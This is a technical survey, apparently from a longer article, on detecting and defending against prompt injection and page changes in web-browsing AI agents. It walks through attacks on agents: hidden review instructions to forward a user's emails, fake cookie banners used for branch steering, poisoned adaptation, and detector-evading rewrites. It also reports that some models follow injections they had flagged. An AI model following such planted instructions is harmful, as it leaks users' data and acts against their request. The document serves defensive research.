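The monitor flags pages on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, which the developer might set so that 95% of ordinary pages pass. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with proposing this confidence score for image classifiers.

A *feature-distance* score uses the network's internal activations instead of its answer. Let $z(x)$ be the list of activations for page $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these lists over the training pages. A common measure of distance is

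$$d(x)=\sqrt{(z(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu)}$$

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the activation averages 4 on training pages, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a value of 6 on a new page is four standard deviations from the mean.

In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted feature distance to agents that operate phones, computers and browsers. They found that the distances of familiar inputs from their common centre form clusters, so they fitted a mixture of bell curves to those distances. On eight datasets, this method improved average accuracy by 23.70% over the best earlier method and made testing only 6.5% slower. But GEM is meant to detect user instructions that the agent can't carry out, not pages written to deceive it.

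Both kinds of score measure something other than unfamiliarity, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An agent may be unsure which of two equally good kettles to choose on a familiar page, or confident on a strange one, as Goodfellow and colleagues' network was on altered digits. Distance can mislead too, since an unusual but harmless page may lie far from the mean. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data, combined scores and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs all failed to fix the mismatch.

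### When unfamiliar inputs can't be detected

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that this is impossible in several settings. The easiest to understand is when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If an honest customer and a paid one write the same review word for word, any rule that accepts one review also accepts the other.

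Detection can be impossible even when familiar and altered pages don't overlap. A detector has seen only a finite number of familiar pages, so a new page could be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something else. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this problem remains even if the detector can use any rule and as many examples as each case requires.

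They also found conditions that make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a familiar example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as it collects more examples. Detection is also possible without such a gap if the two groups don't overlap and the probabilities of one of them vary smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because common benchmarks have properties like these.

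Often, no such gap separates a hostile web page from harmless ones. If distance depends on a page's overall content, a page with one hostile sentence added to a review is closer to its clean version than most harmless pages are to one another. Fang and colleagues conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

### Testing whether the stream has changed

A developer who can wait for many pages can compare whole collections, which is easier than judging one page. Rabanser and colleagues tested this procedure on images:

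1. Collect a set of trusted inputs and a set of recent ones.
2. Reduce each input to a short list of numbers, such as the probabilities that the classifier gives to its possible answers.
3. For each number, find the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions:

$$Z=\sup_z\big|F_{\text{trusted}}(z)-F_{\text{recent}}(z)\big|$$

4. Raise an alarm if any gap is too large to be chance. With $K$ numbers and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, test each number at 5% divided by $K$.

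Suppose the agent's confidence is below 0.6 on 20 of 100 trusted pages and on 50 of 100 recent ones. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of confidence is then at least 0.30. If the monitor tracks only one number, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. With only 20 pages in each set, the limit would be about 0.43, and a gap of 0.30 could easily be due to chance.

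Rabanser and colleagues applied shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes to handwritten digits and small photographs. The classifier's own probabilities worked best as the short list of numbers. The table shows how often the test then detected the shift:

| Share of inputs affected | 50 recent images | 1,000 recent images | 10,000 recent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 66% |
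| 50% | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 84% | 86% |

A shift can set off an alarm without harming the model's performance. The test flagged the standard split of the handwritten digits because the sixes slant differently in the training and test sets, a harmless difference. To find out whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell recent inputs from trusted ones. They then checked the original model's answers on the inputs that the second classifier most confidently classified as recent. This took far fewer correct labels than checking the whole sample.

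Repeating the test creates another problem. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer who tests every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. A *sequential test* avoids this by accumulating evidence as pages arrive. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an observation before the change and $q$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose an agent normally fails to find the button it wants on 5% of pages, and a redesign would raise this to 20%. Each failure adds 1.39 to the total and each success subtracts 0.17. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 7, false alarms are at least 1,100 pages apart on average, and the redesign triggers an alarm after roughly 50 pages.

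This calculation assumes that pages are independent, but consecutive pages in one task usually come from the same site. Rabanser and colleagues leave streams of related inputs to future work. They also warn that their method isn't a defence against worst-case attackers, because it can reduce very different inputs to the same short list of numbers.

### Why a familiar-looking hostile page gets through

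An attacker might replace one of the 40 reviews on the kettle page with a message to shopping assistants. The layout, prices and photographs stay the same, so the page's activations may barely change. If the agent treats the message as an instruction, its confidence in its next click may also be high. Neither the activation score nor the confidence score would then be a reason to flag the page.

The stream test does no better, because hostile pages are too rare. If a share $\pi$ of recent pages is altered and the rest are unchanged, the true gap between the cumulative distributions can't exceed $\pi$, however strange the altered pages are. With one hostile page in 1,000, the gap is at most 0.001. The test would need about 3.7 million pages in each set to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

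A harmless redesign, by contrast, can set off all these alarms at once, so a monitor for hostile pages has to look for signs of an attack rather than novelty.

### Detectors that attackers can study

Researchers first tried to detect attacks on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined. Three of the detectors used a neural network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, two of these caught about 98% of altered images when the attacker didn't know a detector was present.

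Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together. For one of the two detectors, they combined both networks into a single function with 11 possible answers, the ten digits and "adversarial". An ordinary attack on this function searches for a picture that it labels as the chosen wrong digit, and any such picture also gets past the detector. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector. On small colour photographs, the same two detectors did poorly even against an attacker who didn't know about them. When they caught 70% of altered pictures, they also flagged 40% of ordinary ones.

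Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against an attacker who had full knowledge of them, and three gave only a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets. Hiding a detector's parameters didn't prevent attacks either, because an attacker could train a similar detector and use the pictures that fooled it against the original.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explained why such detectors should be hard to build. Suppose a system answers correctly on a clean input $x$ and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either answers correctly or rejects it. Anyone could turn this system into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

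1. Give the altered input $\hat x$ to the system. If it answers, use that answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that input.

The search always finds an input that the system accepts, because the system accepts the clean input $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$. The system never gives a wrong answer on an input that close to $x$, so the final answer is correct.

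The search is far too slow for practical use, but it provides a check on published claims. If a detector kept 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, that would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at a limit of 4. The best known classifier without extra data reached about 79% at that limit. Tramèr found that the reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

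The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of characters edited. If a detector could reliably protect an agent against reviews altered by up to 200 characters, then it would also be possible to build an agent that acts correctly after changes of up to 100 characters, though it might be slow. A slow search might conceivably achieve this, but nobody yet knows how to use extra computation of this kind to make an agent robust.

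### BrowseSafe++ and its matched pages

Detectors for web agents usually learn from pages with and without injections. If the two groups come from different sites, the detector can learn a shortcut, such as treating forum pages as hostile. For BrowseSafe++ (October 2026), Chen and colleagues avoided this with 38,675 matched pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present.

Of these pairs, 32,187 contain injections from live websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing classifier and a keyword search picked out about 1.09 million different candidate pages. Three language models then classified each page twice, checking for a real attempt to redirect an agent, and 5.3% of the pages got the required four of six votes. The researchers kept each injection's wording, rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy and made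 a clean copy. They rendered every page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and checked that the injection appeared in all four.

This selection leaves out attacks that neither the first filters nor the models could recognise, so scores on BrowseSafe++ may be higher than they would be on all attacks in circulation. The attacks also keep changing. In the first three quarters of 2026, the collection gained 133 new combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal, on top of the 481 seen in 2025.

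Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, two small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each. One reads the text views and the other reads screenshots. Training rewards a detector for classifying each page correctly and also for giving the attacked page $x^+$ a higher score $f$ than its clean copy $x^-$. The second part of the loss is

$$\lambda\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)}\big)$$

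which is small once the attacked page leads by more than the margin $m$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this part counts. When the text detector checks a new page, it scores overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and uses the highest score, so a single hostile sentence can't hide in a long page.

The table compares it with larger models that received written instructions for spotting injections. Each cell gives *recall*, the share of attacked pages flagged, and then the false-positive rate. The recall figures follow from the published accuracy, F1 scores and false-positive rates:

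| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |

The small detector had an advantage because it was trained on pairs built the same way as the test pairs. Even so, its low false-positive rate is useful, and it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models. The screenshot detector caught about 93% of attacks, with 6.1% false positives.

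The page view affected which attacks a detector caught, even though every view contained the whole injection. On Markdown, recall fell by about 4 points for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as those that give the agent a new role or new preferences. Checking several views can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of three views counted, though false alarms from the three views would also add up.

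### Why most alarms are false

Half of the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test contain an injection, but hostile pages are rare in ordinary browsing. If a share $\pi$ of pages is hostile, the detector's recall is $r$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one in 1,000 of a million pages were hostile, BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML would flag about 980 of the 1,000 hostile pages and about 13,500 (1.35%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged pages would be hostile.

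Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.83% and recall to about 97%. It helps, but the result still depends mainly on how common hostile pages are:

| Hostile pages | Real alarms, normal threshold | Real alarms, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 10% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.06% | 0.09% |

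The last row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in a web archive, which understates the risk for some tasks.

False alarms also add up over a task. If they were independent, a rate of 1.35% per page would interrupt 24% of harmless 20-page tasks at least once, and the 7.4% rate on Markdown would interrupt 79%. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by putting the Markdown detector in front of it and replacing each flagged page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. An adaptive attacker still got through on most tasks.

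A second check on flagged pages could remove many false alarms. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed every page that BrowseSafe-Guard flagged, and the two models made independent mistakes, about 59% of the remaining alarms would be real where one page in 1,000 is hostile. But the two together would catch only about 78% of injections. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a tutorial or support page full of instructions can confuse both.

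### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

An agent may need a separate detector even if its own model can recognise injections, because the model may still follow them. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models. Each model classified the Markdown version of a page and, in a separate run, carried out the user's task on that page. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the classification test.

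On a simple average, the models flagged roughly 78% of all attacked Markdown pages. Injections that a model followed were nearly as likely to have been flagged as any others, so recognising injections on request did little to stop the models from following them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged at least 97% of attacked Markdown pages, but Sonnet 5 flagged and then followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

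The test may exaggerate the danger in two ways. The agents had instructions to finish the whole task without pausing for confirmation. The judge also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone specified only in the injection. But neither explains the tenfold difference between two models that were almost equally good at detection.

### WARD's robustness and the pop-ups that defeated it

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, set out to build a detector that would work on unfamiliar sites and against new attacks, where earlier detectors often failed. The original BrowseSafe detector caught only 19% of attacks on WARD's test pages, partly because it processes only text and so misses attacks that appear only in a screenshot.

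WARD reads the user's request, the HTML and the screenshot. Cao and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. It learned from about 177,000 examples covering 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media. Harmless text appeared in the same kinds of places as the injections.
2. It learned to resist text aimed at the detector itself, such as a fake verdict that the page is harmless. Without this stage, such text cut one version's recall on an outside benchmark to 17%.
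3. An attacker model repeatedly rewrote injections until they got past WARD, and WARD trained on the successful ones.

Both sizes of the finished detector caught every attack on four outside benchmarks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the detector flagged about 0.25% of the 7,605 harmless steps. In a separate test on text tasks such as summarising and answering questions, adaptive attacks succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 92% against two older defences. If one page in 1,000 were hostile and the false-positive rate were 0.25%, only 29% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. That share is still about four times the share for BrowseSafe-Guard.

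These results are hard to reconcile with those from AdaptiveVPI, the benchmark in which WARD stopped almost none of the deceptive pop-ups. The most likely explanation is that the two projects tested different kinds of shift. WARD's outside benchmarks used different sites, layouts and wording, but most of their attacks still contained explicit instructions for the agent. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups contain an ordinary request and a button whose destination is hidden.

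Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced each pop-up's text with a legitimate notice and removed the harmful destination:

| | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, agent with screenshot only | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, agent with element list and screenshot | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, screenshot only | 1.1% | 38.9% |
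| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, element list and screenshot | 1.1% | 76.7% |

After retraining, the false-alarm rate also rose on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, the older benchmark, from zero to 45.6% for the first agent and 42.1% for the second. The detector had apparently learned to treat a pop-up as a sign of an attack. The 0% result is also weak evidence about new attacks, because the detector had trained on the benchmark's own pages.

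Adding matched harmless pop-ups to the training data, like the clean copies in BrowseSafe++, might reduce the false alarms, but only if the detector receives information that distinguishes harmless pop-ups from malicious ones. A real sign-in request and a fake one can have identical wording and differ only in the button's destination. If the detector doesn't check the destination, the two cases overlap and no rule can classify both correctly.

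## Designing an agent that tolerates altered pages

Some altered pages will reach the agent whatever the developer does. If a page is only unfamiliar, the agent should still be able to finish the task. If a hostile page misleads the agent, the design should keep the harm small.

### Adapting to a changed page

*Test-time adaptation* means adjusting a deployed system using the inputs it receives, without knowing the right answers for them. Some methods update the model's weights, while others change only how the agent chooses its next action.

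SkillShift-Bench, which showed that stored skills often fail on changed sites, comes with a method that leaves both the weights and the skills alone. At each step of this method, called MPCR, the agent does the following:

1. It proposes up to two actions, which can be stored skills or ordinary clicks and typing.
2. It checks the current page for evidence that each action can be carried out.
3. It scores the actions on that evidence, and a language model compares them and picks one.
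4. It carries the outcome into the next decision.

Suppose a newsletter dialog covers the kettle page. A stored skill for filling the basket would try to click a button that the dialog blocks. The check on the page detects the dialog, so closing it should rank higher than running the skill.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini one fixed library of skills and compared MPCR with ASI, the method that had learned them:

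| Success rate | ASI | MPCR |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar version, clean | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Familiar version, altered layout and code | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Familiar version, blocking dialogs | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Another version, clean | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Another version, altered layout and code | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| Another version, blocking dialogs | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The gain is real but small, and the agent still failed four out of five tasks when dialogs appeared on an unfamiliar version.

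Chen and colleagues also analysed an idealised planner that learns from recent tasks while staying close to its earlier behaviour. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for each task that also stays close to that behaviour. The upper bound on regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of tasks and the cube root of the total change in the site. If the total change stays fixed, eight times as many tasks quadruple the bound, so the bound per task halves. If the site keeps changing by a similar amount between tasks, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so the loss per task may not shrink. The proof assumes a finite set of situations and a total amount of change known in advance, so it supports the idea behind MPCR but doesn't cover MPCR itself.

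MPCR checks whether an action is possible, not whether it is safe, so clicking a working button in a fake sign-in dialog would pass the check.

### How an attacker can corrupt adaptation

Suppose an agent scores each button and clicks only those that score above 4. Right buttons score 5 and wrong ones 3, in equal numbers. If a dark theme lowers every score by 2, the agent stops clicking anything. It works again if it resets the threshold to the average of recent scores, now 2, because right buttons score 3 and wrong ones 1. However, updating weights on unlabelled pages gives an attacker a way to affect the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

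Now let an attacker supply a tenth of the recent buttons, each built to score 14. The average becomes

$$0.9\times 2+0.1\times 14=3.2$$

and the agent rejects every right button, including those on honest sites. This is a calculation rather than a measured attack, but methods that adjust many weights have the same weakness. Some train the model to be more confident in its own answers. If the model confidently follows an injection, the update strengthens the mistake.

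Changed weights also stay with the agent when it moves to another site. Stored notes can have a similar effect. In experiments, the Security and Privacy Research Lab at the University of Washington found that text planted in agents' memory files can be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one. A developer can discard all updates after each task, but the agent then loses anything useful it learned.

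### One request through two agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the price of a kettle at three shops and email the best offer to Ana. A review at one shop contains a hidden instruction for assistants to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger.

If an unrestricted agent follows the review, it can open the inbox and send the emails, because it has the tools to do both.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe its two models. A *planner* sees the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent opens any page. A *quarantined* model reads the pages but can't change the program. For the kettle, the program might be:

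```
offers = []
for shop in ["shop-a", "shop-b", "shop-c"]:
    page  = open(shop)
    price = read(page, "price of this kettle", type=number)
    offers.add(shop, price)
best = lowest(offers)
send_email(to="ana@example.com", text=best)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the program. It can also track where each value came from and who may read it, and refuse an action that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might require the email address to come from the user's request.

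| What the page does | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to forward the user's emails | May forward them | Can't, because the program never opens the inbox |
| Tells the agent to send the result to someone else | May send it | Can't, because the request fixed the address |
| Tells the agent to buy the kettle | May buy it | Can't, because the program has no purchase step |
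| Shows £19 for a kettle that costs £29 | Recommends that shop | Recommends that shop |

The false price gets through because the program has to choose the shop by price, as the user asked. A type check on the answer would reject a paragraph of instructions but accept 19, which is a valid number. The restrictions do limit the effect of the false price, which can change only the shop and price Ana receives.

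A check at purchase may also miss the lie. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that a checkout request may contain only item numbers. The agent must then read the total from the screen, where it may confuse the shop's price with a similar-looking one in an advertisement or review. A payment confirmation that shows the amount actually charged would help a user who buys the kettle, but not Ana, who has only the email.

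### Labelling data and checking where it goes

A plan fixed in advance doesn't suit every task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, an agent that chooses each step as it goes and controls what data can influence. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from $x$ and $y$ is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

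$$R_x\cap R_y$$

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels before it acts. Its two basic rules are:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- Data may leave only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

A planner that had read the hostile review would count as influenced by untrusted data, and the trusted-action rule would stop it from sending any email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text behind a variable name, which the planner can pass on without seeing the contents. If the plan depends on those contents, the planner can query an isolated model that has no tools. A yes-or-no answer limits the attacker's influence on the plan to one bit. For example, the planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request and,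 if it does, have the isolated model put the date and names straight into a calendar entry.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The percentages are tasks completed without an attack, and the last column counts successful injections in a separate test:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
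| Ordinary agent with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding text recovered some of the tasks that the rules alone would have blocked. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Some failures are intended, such as those on banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file it has no reason to trust.

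The zeros do not cover attacks that changed only the wording of a result without changing the agent's steps or leaking private data, because Costa and colleagues left those out. A false price would be one such attack.

### Agents that work from screens

These designs are harder to apply when the agent clicks on a screen. A call to `send_email` has an obvious meaning, but a click at a given point might open a photograph or confirm a payment. The planner also can't predict whether a cookie banner will appear.

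Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches for the situations it could foresee. At each branch point, the program checks the screen for a condition, such as a visible cookie banner, and takes the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

The restrictions reduced performance substantially. Of 109 computer tasks that an unrestricted agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the restricted version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% of performance retained therefore counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

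Branches also create a weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. An advertiser can draw a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already includes clicking on cookie banners, so the agent clicks the fake one and ends up on the advertiser's site. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's code nor asking another model for a second opinion reliably stopped such attacks.

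COBRA, the design by Zingrillo and colleagues, sets limits on each branch before the agent sees any page. The limits can restrict which sites the branch contacts and which values it sends. COBRA checks the requests that leave the browser, because a request reveals more about an action than the click that caused it. On 74 attacks, an ordinary agent failed 90.5% of the time and Foerster and colleagues' design failed 87.8% of the time. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark, including these 74, and kept 97% of the earlier design's success on clean tasks.

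That benchmark was built alongside the defence, so a score of zero on it is weaker evidence than the same score on an outside test would be. In a check of 30 sets of limits, one let through an operation the user hadn't authorised. Utility also remains a problem. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 39% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, while an unrestricted agent completed 51%.

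*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer to unrestricted performance by planning one step at a time. It covers reviews, advertisements and other untrusted regions with labelled blanks. The planner sees the masked page and writes a short program for the next action, including any question for an isolated model to answer about a blank. Another model then finds the right button, also on the masked page, so an advertisement can't mislead it about where to click. Choudhary and colleagues showed the need for this protection by attacking a version of CaMeL for screens. In four of five runs, altered content made it downvote one post when its plan was to upvote another.

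On 400 web tasks, each run five times with three leading models, the success rates were:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 55.1% |
| Secure-CUA | 53.6% |
| CaMeL for screens | 13.2% |

In runs without attacks, Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unrestricted agent. Its security rests on a proof that assumes the masks cover everything an attacker can write. The researchers wrote the masking rules by hand for four websites, but a developer would need reliable rules for every site the agent visits.

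### Keeping websites apart

Under the *same-origin policy*, browsers stop code from one origin (roughly, one site) from reading a page from another, even if both are open at once. An agent can undo this protection by reading both pages and copying text between them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They made test sites with pages embedded in frames, opened others in separate tabs, and asked each agent to summarise or answer questions about what it could see:

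| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

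An agent's ability to read embedded frames becomes dangerous if a prompt injection also succeeds. An attacker's page could embed a page from the user's bank and include instructions for the agent to type its summary into a form that submits itself. When the user asks for a summary, the attacker receives the bank details. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this kind of theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test sites. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for the attack, but an injection would still have to succeed against them. The bank must also allow other sites to embed its page.

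Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, and Perplexity later declined it too, according to the University of Washington. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets feature is meant to limit the agent to sites related to its task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agentic browsers often carried data between sites even without an attack. Their remedy, SOPGuard, restores the separation between sites and asks the user before data crosses it.

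Strict separation is a poor fit for the kettle request, because the agent has to send prices from three shops to an email service. It also misses attacks that stay within one site, such as an instruction to post the user's account details in a public review. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels individual parts of a page. On a trusted shop's page, the heading with the price would count as trusted, a review as untrusted, and the saved card as readable only by the user and the shop.

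They tested this on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To make the test as hard as possible, they let the attacker dictate the model's response whenever it had read untrusted text:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53–73% |
| UCM, which masks text that users post | 5–7% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But each site's operator has to supply the labels. On a trusted site, anything without a label counts as trusted and public, so if a shop forgets to label its reviews, the agent will trust them.

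### Asking the user

Most of these designs ask the user when a rule would otherwise block an action. Too many requests cause *confirmation fatigue*, in which people approve without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the approvals different agents need. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in total across the tasks it completed. FIDES, which asks only when an action would break a rule, needed about 19.

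Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is given the rules and tries to plan around them. With no approvals, it completed 59% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked. With a newer model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten errands, one approval can replace ten. But a user who vouches for an email containing a hidden instruction also approves that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would spot and reject harmful actions, so their counts measure how often users must decide, not how well.

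Some confirmations are unnecessary. The user already named Ana in the kettle request, so asking again would add to the fatigue and provide little extra protection.

### Tools that websites declare

A site can also offer agents named operations, such as `add_to_basket(product, quantity)`, so that they don't have to find the right button. A redesign that moves the button needn't affect the operation, and it is far easier to write a rule about "add to basket" than about a click.

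Zingrillo and colleagues measured COBRA's security benefit on copies of GitLab and Reddit, with and without approved lists of the sites' operations. When COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, it blocked all five attacks that sent data elsewhere but none of the 14 that misused the site itself. With the lists, it blocked all 19. A crawler can draft a list for a site that doesn't publish one, but the drafts covered every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 browser tasks.

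Tools bring their own risks. Chrome's guidance on WebMCP, a system that lets websites declare tools, warns that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools they trust, as reported in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026). A tool's description can contain an injection, and the tool's owner can change the description after the user has approved it. COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of each approved description and asks the user to approve it again if it changes.

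A fingerprint can't show what happens on the site's server. In a test of 1,223 attacks through tools, COBRA blocked the 1,210 that changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. It missed the other 13, in which the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and only the server's hidden behaviour differed. A declared `get_price` tool has the same limit. It would stop an advertisement from passing off its own figure as the shop's price, but a dishonest shop could still return £19 for a kettle that costs £29.
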